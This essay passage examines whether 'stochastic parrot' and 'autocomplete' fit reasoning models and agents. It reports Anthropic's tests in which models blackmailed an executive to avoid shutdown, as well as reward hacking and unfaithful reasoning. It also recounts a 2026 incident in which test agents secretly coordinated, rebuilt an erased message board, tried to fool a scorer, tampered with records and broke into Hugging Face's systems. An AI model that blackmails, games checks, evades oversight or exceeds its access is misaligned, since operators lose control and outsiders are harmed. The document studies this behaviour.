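The proofs that have passed such checks are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only repeat what they have read. A critic can answer, perhaps correctly, that the model combined known methods in a new way, but mathematicians prove many of their theorems that way, and nobody concludes that they are parroting.

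### Does the working show how the model got there?

A reasoning model's working may not be an accurate record of its thoughts. OpenAI suggested in 2024 that people might one day monitor the working for signs that a model was manipulating a user, but added the condition "assuming it is faithful and legible".

Researchers have found that the working often fails the first half of this condition. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in the working 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a similar gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum and separately working out its last digit. When asked how it had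 done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

*Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 study of DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI model, suggests that whether the written working reflects how a model reaches its answer depends on the question. On easy questions of fact, researchers could read the final answer from the model's internal activity long before the working revealed it, so much of the working was for show. On hard science questions, the answer developed during the working. The models wrote phrases such as "wait" mostly in responses where their internal answer shifted considerably. R1-Zero's "aha moment" may therefore have marked a real change of course, even if it involved no feeling of surprise.

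DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the model's working in one language, which made the working easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) question the assumption that models have to reason in natural language. If developers find that models do better with working that people can't follow, they will have to choose between performance and the monitoring OpenAI had in mind.

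Bender and Inie object to the terms "reasoning" and "chain of thought" because they describe software as if it were a person. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

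The advice to use a neutral name works well here. If OpenAI had called o1's written reasoning "G0034", readers would have been less inclined to trust it as an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, and the experiments with hints show that their caution would have been justified. But o1's score on the AIME would have been the same, and people would still have had to explain why the model does so much better when it writes out this reasoning before answering.

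### How the criticism changed

After o1 and R1, Bender and Hanna's 2023 statement that language models can't reason became difficult to defend as an account of what the models could do. Critics increasingly argued instead that the models imitate reasoning without doing any, that they fail outside familiar cases, or that nobody can hold them accountable for their conclusions.

These claims come from different people, so the change isn't simply a retreat. Marcus has been predicting failure on unfamiliar cases for decades. Bender's position has hardly changed. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she says the systems don't reason or create, and in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) she still says language models only manipulate the form of language.

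She also told El Español that people see humanity in these machines partly because companies hired writers to produce dialogues and possible answers for them. This helps explain why chatbots sound friendly, and it applies to some of R1's later training. It can't explain R1-Zero's gains in mathematics, because nobody gave that model human solutions to copy during the training that produced those gains.

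In her May 2026 post, Bender complained that people treat every new model as a refutation of "stochastic parrot", although the phrase was never a hypothesis. She has a point about the definitional part of her view. If meaning requires a speaker who intends to convey something, no exam score can make a model such a speaker. Bender and Inie make this explicit when they write that "even the most flawless execution" of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent.

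But people who use the phrase to predict that a model will fail at something are proposing a hypothesis, whatever Bender intended. She and Koller made such a prediction themselves with the example "Three plus five equals".

The evidence refutes the view that a model can only reproduce stretches of its training text, and the view that it can't prepare for anything beyond the next word. It also refutes the claim that models cannot reason, if reasoning means solving a new problem through intermediate steps that make a correct answer more likely. If reasoning requires a model's stated steps to be the ones it actually used, models often fall short, although people also misreport how they reached a conclusion.

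The claim that models fail outside familiar cases still holds, but in a weaker form. The orbit and disc tests showed real failures, but the results apply only to the models tested, so researchers have to test new models again. Reasoning models don't change the claim about accountability. Even if a model produces a correct proof, it can't be held accountable for it, so a journal would still need a person to take responsibility for publishing it.

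### Better reasoning and bad goals

These results weaken the part of the legislator's argument that relied on the models' lack of understanding. They don't show that a reasoning model has harmful goals. A model that solves twelve more problems on the AIME has become better at mathematics, but its score can't be used to tell whether it would deceive its owner.

Better reasoning can make some misuse harder. OpenAI trained o1 to reason about its safety rules. In the company's own tests, an early version of o1 responded safely to 93.4% of a set of difficult prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. The prompts included attempts to trick the model into breaking the rules. The same skill would make the model more useful to anyone who got past the rules, since careful reasoning also helps with tasks such as building a weapon.

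The change in training bears more directly on agentic risk than the exam scores do. One reason to doubt that a text predictor could pursue a goal was that it might drift into a different text. Rewarding correct answers discourages this, because an attempt that drifts gets no reward. Within a single problem, a reasoning model therefore has something like a goal in the behavioural sense, in that it keeps trying approaches until it has an answer likely to pass the check. DeepSeek's results do not show that this persistence extends beyond the problem.

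A model can also learn to pass a check without doing what the check's writers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge R1-Zero's answers because it had found that models exploit such judges during long training. When it later trained R1, it used rewards based on preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, for the same reason. OpenAI also reported "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its tests of o1.

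## What has happened to the phrases since models began to act as agents?

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which language models, working as agents in a simulated company, blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down. In the best-known version, the model managed the company's email under the name Alex, had instructions to serve American interests, and could send messages without approval. Emails in the inbox showed that the executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use the affair, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

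Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that an inbox with a secret, a threat and a deadline reads like the opening of a thriller. They thought that putting the important facts close together might have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act has to go off later. Someone who regards a model as autocomplete can therefore reply that it only continued a familiar plot. Anthropic later gave a similar explanation for a case of blackmail by Claude, tracing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi.

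One result fits this reply less well. In a variant of the test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. A program that was simply finishing a thriller should have been just as likely to blackmail the executive when it had identified the scene as invented. However, it may also have learned to continue the story of an assistant that behaves well in tests. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about those runs could explain the difference.

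### Why a role can still do harm

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) set out the role-play reading two years before these tests. A company can turn a base model into a chatbot by placing a hidden text before the conversation that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such a character plausibly would. The user's messages add to the character's description or override it, which is how the researchers explain declarations of love like Sydney's.

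The three researchers think it is slightly misleading to compare the model to an actor with a script, because the model doesn't commit to one character in advance. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may pick nothing and only give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time. They suggest that a model similarly keeps open a range of characters, which narrows as the conversation grows.

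On this view, a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true self behind the characters. When it writes that it would put its own survival before a user's, it draws on what people write when they are afraid of dying, or on films such as *2001* and *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on people to save themselves.

Shanahan and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring but warn against taking too much comfort in it. An agent that plays a character with an instinct for survival could do "at least as much harm as a real human facing a severe threat". If an agent with access to email tricks someone into sending money to a real bank account, the victim loses the money even though the agent was only playing a swindler. Stories about murderous machines are so common in training text that the researchers fear agents will act them out.

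"It is only playing a character" sounds like "it only predicts the next word", but people can predict more from it. It implies that a model is more likely to act like the machine in a film about rogue AI if its prompt resembles the start of such a film. The blackmail tests fit that prediction. The phrase also suggests changing the prompt and the stories in the training text.

The researchers were discussing base models, though, and wrote that they didn't know how well the role-play reading would apply after reinforcement learning. They thought the distinction between the characters and the system that produces them might "start to break down". If developers repeatedly reward a model for finishing tasks, it may develop behavior that stays the same whichever character it plays.

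### A parrot author's case against autonomous agents

In February 2025, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli of Hugging Face published "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed". They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses among options, then selects tools, then decides how many steps to take. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, so nobody should build systems at the highest one.

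An article in MIT Technology Review recalled a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by comparing reports from different warning systems. A machine with permission to respond on its own might not have compared them.

The argument doesn't depend on an agent understanding or wanting anything. If nobody vouches for a model's words, it is a bad idea to let software carry them out unchecked. The legislator who sees no need for a safety law holds a similar view of language models but draws the opposite conclusion.

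The paper's weak point is the line it draws at full autonomy. If an agent asks an employee to approve every command, and 300 requests arrive in a day, the employee will probably soon approve them without reading them. The system would then count as supervised on the paper's scale even though nobody was supervising it.

### From parrots to flocks

Coding agents improved quickly in late 2025, and some writers began to blame the parrot metaphor for critics' failure to notice. Dan Kagan-Kans made this argument in "The left is missing out on AI", an article in the newsletter Transformer. He wrote that much of the intellectual left had adopted the idea that models only produce plausible sequences of words, and therefore considered fundamental questions about AI's present and future abilities "settled". In "On Flocks", a post on Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio quotes his remark that "AI-as-autocomplete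 was maybe a defensible position" in 2023, when chatbots were "more toy than tool".

Kagan-Kans is right that the description doesn't settle those questions, but it doesn't become false just because chatbots have turned from toys into tools.

In February, the artist and critic Salvaggio answered Kagan-Kans in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026). He accepts that models can write code and keep rewriting it until it works, but he says of the stochastic parrot, "The frame holds." He argues that agents are stacks of parrots whose outputs interact, which makes them a "stochastic flock". He compares them to the programs that trade shares at high speed.

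Most of Salvaggio's essay is about what could go wrong when people rely on such systems. In one example, a household budget program has a fixed value that suits the single man who made it but leads to overdraft fees for a single mother. In another, a small town's rubbish collection schedule turns out to depend on a file that the program deletes every night. Salvaggio argues that critics' objections about accountability, labour and energy never depended on the technology being useless, so its usefulness doesn't refute them.

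That is a good defence of those objections, but it leaves out the risk that agents will work around the limits people have set for them. The image of a flock would suit that danger well. He discusses five other problems: unreviewed software, errors that build on each other, lost accountability, the habit of treating social problems as coding problems, and waste. All five arise because people deploy software carelessly or trust it too much.

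Cybernetic Forests reports that later in 2026 a vice-president at Anthropic shared a diagram of Claude instances regulating other instances. Salvaggio took the diagram as support for "flocks", but in the same post on the social network Bluesky he said that he was stepping back from the parrot frame for agents. He had found that many people stop listening once they hear "stochastic parrots". After reading Mitchell's *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), which distinguishes language models from whole AI systems, he had also begun to doubt that "flocks" was the right extension of the metaphor.

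Bender objected to Salvaggio's retreat from the phrase. She thought the anger at it was "not unrelated to misogyny", and she asked him to examine the privilege that allowed him to walk away. He agreed about the misogyny, noting that the metaphor for language models that had attracted the most sustained hostility came from a group of women. Misogyny may well explain some of the hostility, but that doesn't show whether the metaphor describes agents accurately.

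A week later Bender criticised Salvaggio's February essay, which opens with "AI technology is advancing." She asked which systems he meant, how he was measuring their advance, whom he was arguing with, and what he believed the models could do that she and her co-authors denied. Salvaggio replied that he meant language models, especially those that write code, and that he was arguing with Kagan-Kans. He said the models sometimes produce the text, code or image that a person asked for, often with hidden drawbacks.

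His answer about measurement was weaker. He said the advance he had in mind was a feat of marketing and user experience, but in February he had also told readers to expect "true advances in the models". Bender was right to ask for a measure, and her own position needs one too, because nobody can know whether an agent is dangerous without finding out what it can do.

Salvaggio suggested a better term, "operational text", for what agents produce. He doesn't believe that a model thinks, but he accepts that what it writes can do a job.

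### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and her colleagues had written their paper. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and had applied fewer safeguards than in its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The people who made the test had included some impossible tasks by mistake.

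OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the shared message board were taking part.

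Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, so they didn't need to attack anyone to get the answers. But they had also read a published description of the test, and inferred from it that an automatic scorer would check how each agent had obtained its answer and fail those that had cheated. Hundreds of them therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records of their work, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

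In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, gives the other reasons agents wrote down for joining. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, while others wanted passwords or computing resources that the group could share. Although the agents tampered with records, they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", because they were mostly trying to trick the scorer.

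OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Its explanation differs slightly from METR's in describing the search for solutions online as a main cause. It identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

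In one example of the last pattern, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and rejoined the attack, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

The investigation had serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, considered almost nothing outside the week of 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse transcripts that were too long for people to read in the time available. OpenAI could remove information that wasn't public, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report mentions. The findings about motives also rest largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what produced their behaviour, as the experiments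 with hints to exam answers showed. The number of agents and the fact of the break-in don't depend on that reasoning.

### How sceptics responded

In July, before these reports came out, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task", using "just" as people do in "just autocomplete". A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's own account of the incident said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These descriptions fit poorly with what the agents had written. OpenAI later published a passage in which one of them described its actions as an attack on a third party and called them "arguably unauthorized". It is debatable whether a program can know this in a human sense, but the attack went on after this information had appeared in the text the program was continuing.

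At the other extreme, Dwarkesh Patel wrote about the rise and fall of agent "civilizations". He compared the agent that set up the message board to Philip of Macedon and a later organiser to Philip's son, Alexander the Great. The journalist Olson (2026) answered in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that such language makes the systems seem human and distracts from failures by people at OpenAI. Olson also objected to describing commercial companies as neutral "labs".

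Much of the dispute was now about anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human traits to things that aren't human. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) introduced the word to business leaders as the term at the centre of AI's "spookiest debate". Anthropomorphism had been one of the concerns behind "stochastic parrot" from the start. Sceptics could raise it without claiming that the agents were incapable, a claim that would have been difficult to make after July.

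According to an essay written with AI assistance in the newsletter Contraptions, the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued that an attacker's ability can be judged only against the defences it faces, and that OpenAI had put very persistent agents into a badly isolated system. She thought that words such as "rogue" could hide the difference between an autonomous machine and a badly specified objective. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to Patel's claims about what the agents felt.

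Seth's objection is strong, because an agent that writes "OH MY GOD!" when it finds a message board gives no more evidence of excitement than LaMDA gave of fear. Khlaaf is right that better security might have prevented the attack. But people who worry about agentic risk also describe agents that pursue a badly specified objective past the limits their operators set. Khlaaf and these people could agree on almost every fact about what happened in July and still disagree about what to call it.

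Bender had addressed a milder case in February, when Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter she writes with Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney, published "Moltbook Is Pure 'AI' Hype". The piece was about whether agents on Moltbook, a website where they posted messages for one another, were really plotting our downfall. Alarming posts on such a site are weak evidence of a plot, since the internet is full of stories about conspiring machines. The messages in July were better evidence of danger, though not of any wish to rule the world, because the agents acted on them and got into another company's computers.

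### Storybooks that act

Farrell and Shalizi, writing in The Economist in the autumn of 2026, described AI agents as "animated storybooks of structured human cultural knowledge that can be set to work". They rejected both the parrot and the "machine god" that some enthusiasts expect.

They take part of this idea from the historian Jacques Barzun, who in 1959 distinguished living intelligence from intellect, the knowledge that people have fixed in writing. A mathematician, for example, can combine results that other people have left in the library instead of starting from nothing. The other part comes from Albert Lord, a scholar of epic poetry. In the 1930s, he and his teacher Milman Parry recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who could perform epics for hours. The singers put each performance together from stock characters, phrases and scenes rather than memorising thousands of lines,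 so no two performances were the same.

Training compresses the mathematics and the adventure stories into one set of statistical patterns. A language model can then recombine them as the singers did. An agent can also use the result. It can submit a proof to Lean, find out that a step fails, and try another. It can attempt a break-in in much the same way.

This account keeps much of the 2021 definition, since the agent still recombines language it has observed. But Farrell and Shalizi call agents "far more than stochastic parrots", because the recombined material includes working knowledge and the agent can use it to act. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the agent understands what it writes. Their essay, which ends by recommending prayer, doesn't treat such agents as harmless.

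They apply the role-play reading to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already asked the agents to play hackers, and the agents could prompt one another to break character on the message board. On this reading, the word "GO", which appeared with a deadline, moved the hesitant agent from a story about a careful assistant into one about a raid.

### Story or goal?

The rival explanation is that the agents were pursuing a goal, at least in the behavioural sense. Training had rewarded them for passing tests, and they kept looking for a way to pass this one.

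Evidence from the July incident favours the goal over stories about hackers as an explanation. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. Stories about hackers are just as available to an agent with a solvable task, so they don't explain why agents with unsolved tasks were so heavily represented. Part of the difference may arise because an agent that solves its task stops early and has less time to find the board.

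The agents also kept returning to methods that OpenAI had blocked. They had begun exchanging messages during training in May. In early July, engineers rebuilt the software the agents were using, which erased their message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. The stories about machines in the training text stayed the same during that run, but rewards were changing the model. OpenAI says the training went on to reinforce the cheating.

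Farrell and Shalizi better explain the "GO" message, which changed nothing about the task or the scorer. Their account also fits the agents that stopped working on their own tasks and described themselves as part of a "swarm". Some risked failing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. An agent that sought only to pass its own task would not do this, but characters in stories often sacrifice themselves for their comrades.

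Even the sacrifices are less clear than they look. Many agents thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have. According to Contraptions, recruiters also sought out agents with little of their computing budget left. Agents in either position gave up very little by helping others. An agent that abandoned a nearly finished, legitimate solution for the group would be stronger evidence of sacrifice.

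The attack doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agents had both a dramatic story and an apparent reason to attack. Researchers could test the explanations separately by putting agents in a sealed copy of the situation and varying the tone of the messages and the usefulness of the attack independently. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true.

| Messages from other agents | Would the attack help the agent pass? | If it is acting out a story | If it is seeking a pass |
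| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent and dramatic | Yes | Joins | Joins |
| Urgent and dramatic | No | Joins | Stays out |
| Plain and technical | Yes | Stays out | Joins |
| Plain and technical | No | Stays out | Stays out |

As far as the July agents could tell from what they had read, they were in the first row's situation. Only the second and third rows are informative. Researchers could create the second situation by truthfully telling the agents that the scorer checks only the final answer, while leaving the excited messages in place. They could create the third by rewriting the messages in the style of a maintenance log.

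Contraptions proposes a related test on a single agent. Researchers would alter the agent's narration and keep everything else as similar as possible. If replacing a dramatic passage with "working on it" changed which files the agent opened next, that would suggest the narration helps drive its behaviour. If nothing changed, the narration would seem to have little or no effect. A positive result wouldn't prove the story account, though, because a plan to reach a goal can also be written in words.

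Researchers could also borrow an idea from the game of twenty questions and restart an agent a hundred times from the moment before it joined the attack. If it broke in on some runs, reported the problem to its operators on others, and wrote an essay about ethics on the rest, that would look like a range of characters. If it broke in on nearly every run, but by different routes, that would be evidence of a goal. Researchers could then block the usual routes to see whether the agent found a new one.

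On the present evidence, goal-seeking explains more of the attack on Hugging Face than the story account does, especially which agents took part and why they continued for days. The story account is stronger for the blackmail tests, where the inbox supplied most of a plot. Both accounts can be true. A story may supply the aim, such as beating the system at any cost, and training may make the model keep pursuing it. Farrell and Shalizi could reasonably call that a role, but an agent that stays in the role through every obstacle poses the same problem for its operators as one that has a goal.

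The difference still affects what developers should do. If stories are mainly responsible, developers should change the training text and keep agents from prompting one another into new roles. If rewards are mainly responsible, those measures will achieve little unless developers also stop rewarding cheating and give agents an acceptable way to give up. An agent that could have earned credit for correctly reporting that its task was impossible would have had much less reason to look for the scorer.

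## Do the phrases affect what people believe about risk?

Kelsey Piper says that describing a chatbot as a next-word predictor misleads readers, and Brookings worries that human-like verbs mislead officials. Researchers can test both claims, because both concern what people believe after reading certain words. Most of the evidence, though, comes from surveys, which can show that two beliefs are correlated but not that a phrase caused either.

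### Researchers who deny understanding

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 active researchers, about 5% of those who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues.

One question was whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Another was whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed.

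If denying that models understand made people dismiss catastrophe, answers to the two questions should be correlated. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, and this pair isn't among them. The weakest correlation on the list is 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the correlation between these two answers is at most about 0.28 in either direction. Even a correlation of that size would leave more than 90% of the variation in one answer unexplained by the other.

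Researchers who doubted that text-only models could understand language also tended to doubt that recent progress leads towards artificial general intelligence (a correlation of 0.42), but they weren't reliably less afraid of the risks. Women were less likely than men to agree that such a model could understand language (37% against 58%), yet 46% of women thought a catastrophe was plausible, more than in the sample as a whole.

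Researchers' opinions of their field better predicted whether they considered a catastrophe plausible. Among those who expected NLP to be good for the world, 32% considered one plausible, compared with 60% of the rest.

The link is weak partly because of the questions. The one about catastrophe covers every kind of AI, so a researcher could think that language models are stochastic parrots and still fear an AI missile-warning system. Some respondents also disliked the reference to "decisions" by AI because they attribute all such decisions to people. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, when few people had seen a language model do anything except write.

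In late 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a newer and larger group, 2,778 AI researchers, about extreme outcomes. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But these figures don't show whether the worried researchers thought of language models as text predictors.

### What the public thinks a chatbot does

Most Americans don't think of a chatbot as autocomplete. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults what an AI system does when someone asks it a question. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed their data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). The most common answer, at 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person writes each answer. Only 28% chose the right answer,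 that it guesses which words should come next, compared with the 25% expected if people had picked at random among the four answers.

Using chatbots didn't seem to help. Among regular users, 27% chose word-guessing and 44% chose the database. Users were also slightly less likely than non-users to know that AI can make things up (49% versus 52%).

The common mistaken beliefs, that a chatbot looks up answers in a database or follows a script, also treat it as mechanical, and they are more reassuring than the truth. A database returns what somebody presumably put there on purpose, and a script can't contain a threat unless its writers included one. "Fancy autocomplete" would be a useful correction for someone who holds either belief. The survey counts word-guessing as the right answer, and although this is close to the description that Piper calls misleading, it is a much better answer than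 the database. Some chatbots do search the web before answering, which may have misled a few respondents.

The phrases also don't appear to have made the American public complacent. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 40% of the 5,119 adults in a Pew survey thought AI would hurt society, and nearly two thirds said it was advancing too quickly. Pew and Searchlight surveyed different people, so the two surveys can't show whether those who know about word prediction worry less.

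Searchlight's survey also covered attitudes to AI, and the full dataset is public, so anyone could check whether the 28% are less worried than the rest. The comparison would have to allow for education, because graduates were better at saying how AI learns to write and may also differ from other people in what they fear.

### The comparisons people volunteer

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." in their own words rather than choose from the descriptions in a multiple-choice question. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The largest were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%).

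No group of comparisons is specifically about parrots or autocomplete. The closest are "mirror" (4%), for people who said that AI imitates, and "synthesizer" (3%), which includes answers about stringing ideas together. Both became less common during the study, while comparisons with a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more common. One person did call AI "a computer predicting the next word" and added that it has no understanding.

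To measure how human-like each comparison was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI" in the sentence:

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

In a made-up example, if the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" 0.3 for "AI is a teacher", then A = log 2, or about 0.69. Any score above zero counts as human-like. The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period. A similar automatic measure of warmth rose by 41%, and one of competence fell by 8%. These measures are more believable as averages than for single answers. For instance, the comparison with a computer predicting the next word was scored as warm.

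The participants then answered questions about whether they trusted AI and would use it. Age, gender, race, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust, and adding the comparisons and their scores raised this to 21%. How much people used AI was the strongest predictor of trust, followed by warmth and competence, while human-likeness was a weaker one.

Trust in AI seems to depend more on whether the comparison is flattering than on whether it is human-like. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, while those who compared it to a library tended to trust it more.

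Cheng and colleagues warn that their data can't show causes. People may trust ChatGPT because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because they have found it useful. The researchers also asked for the comparison first, which may have influenced the later answers. They didn't ask how dangerous people thought AI was, so they can't rule out that someone who called it a god both trusted and feared it.

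### Experiments that change the description

An experiment can avoid confusing cause with effect by assigning descriptions at random. Outside AI, experiments have produced mixed results on whether a metaphor can change opinions about policy. In some that Cheng and colleagues cite, people who read crime described as a virus preferred rehabilitation, while those who read it described as a beast preferred punishment. Steen and colleagues looked for the same effect in four experiments published in 2014 and didn't find it.

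*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), which Emily Bender co-wrote, reports the experiment closest to the dispute about AI. The researchers gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products in either human-like or plain language. The human-like versions described a product as thinking, acting, communicating or having a biological nature. Overall, people were no more likely to trust products described in human-like language, and the kind of product mattered more than the wording.

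This result gives little support to the idea that plain wording cures misplaced trust. A leading critic of human-like wording co-wrote the study, so the result is unlikely to reflect a wish to defend the industry. But the participants only read about the products and said how they felt. They might respond differently to a chatbot they had used for a month.

In two other experiments, people did talk to a system. Khadpe and colleagues (2020) told 260 people that an AI assistant was like something more or less competent, such as a professional or a toddler, and then had them use it. The participants believed they were using an AI, but a human operator wrote every reply without knowing which comparison they had read. People rated the assistant more highly when it had been compared to something less competent, presumably because it did better than they expected. A modest label can therefore make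 people more willing to rely on a system once they have tried it, which is the opposite of what someone who uses "parrot" as a warning wants.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) told each of 310 people that a mental health support chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who saw it as caring also found it more trustworthy and effective, although all three descriptions were of the same system. Of the people told it was caring, 88% believed the description, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. People may therefore resist an alarming description more than a pleasant one, at least when the chatbot they are using behaves well.

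A chatbot's behaviour may matter more than any label. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied more than 2,000 conversations. Warmth and an apparent grasp of the user's state of mind predicted how human the chatbot seemed and how much people trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not human-likeness. The effects were stronger for personal topics, such as relationship advice, than for factual ones. If behaviour does matter more than labels, a company that wants people to remember they are using software should probably change how the chatbot talks before it changes the product description.

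### Complacency and credulity

There is little evidence for the fear that mechanical descriptions make people complacent. The NLP survey counts against the simplest version of it, since researchers could deny that text-only models understand language and still expect a catastrophe. But researchers know about other kinds of AI and other ways for things to go wrong. A legislator who has heard only that chatbots predict words knows fewer other reasons to worry, so the phrase might affect him more.

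The opposite fear, that human-like descriptions make people too trusting, is older and has somewhat more support. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cites research in which users were more likely to believe information from more human-like chatbots. It also warns that people might blame the system instead of its developers, but says there was little research on such effects. Later work supports this fear mainly where a chatbot seems warm or people believe it cares about them. The experiment on product descriptions suggests that replacing "thinks" with "calculates" has little effect by itself.

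The same person can make both errors. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up answers in a database may trust it when it gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and also see no reason to worry about an agent with access to a hospital's computers. Telling that person "it guesses the next word" would help with the first error but might make the second worse. Describing what the agent is permitted to do would address the second directly.

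### Testing the phrases themselves

None of these experiments tested "autocomplete" or "stochastic parrot", and none measured belief in catastrophe. A study that did both could give every participant the same short description of an AI agent that reads email and runs commands, then add a different sentence for each randomly assigned group.

| Added sentence | What it would test |
| --- | --- |
| None | The starting point for comparison |
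| "It is autocomplete." | Whether the description reassures people |
| "It is just autocomplete." | Whether the reassurance comes from "just" |
| "It is a stochastic parrot." | Whether the metaphor differs from the plain description |
| "It thinks and makes decisions." | Whether human-like wording raises trust, fear or both |
| "It predicts words, and its makers rewarded it for finishing tasks." | Whether a fuller description removes any false reassurance |

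Half of each group would also read about what agents had done in tests. If "autocomplete" reassured only the people who hadn't read about the tests, the remedy would be to publish test results, and there would be less reason to argue about the phrase.

The researchers would ask how likely such systems are to cause a million deaths, whether an agent might work around its operators' limits, and whether the law should require safety tests. Questions about particular harms would be better than questions about AI in general, because people expect different effects in different areas. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, but only 19% expected a positive effect on the economy. To measure trust, the researchers could have a chatbot give a wrong answer and see who follows it.

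The phrases could also lead people to wonder whether they, too, only string words together. *LLMorphism* (2026) is about people who come to see themselves as language models, and Bender fears a similar effect from the joke that everyone is a parrot.

The study would need some questions with known answers, such as whether agents in a real test kept communicating after engineers had erased their message board. Without them, researchers could mistake lower worry among people who read "autocomplete" for complacency when the comparison group was too worried. If the people who read "autocomplete" were less worried and also got more of the questions wrong, the phrase would have misled them.

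The effect of one sentence is likely to be small. Even the headlines about extinction in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people only slightly more worried. Suppose that 40% of people with no added sentence think a catastrophe is plausible, and that "autocomplete" lowers this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, the study would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

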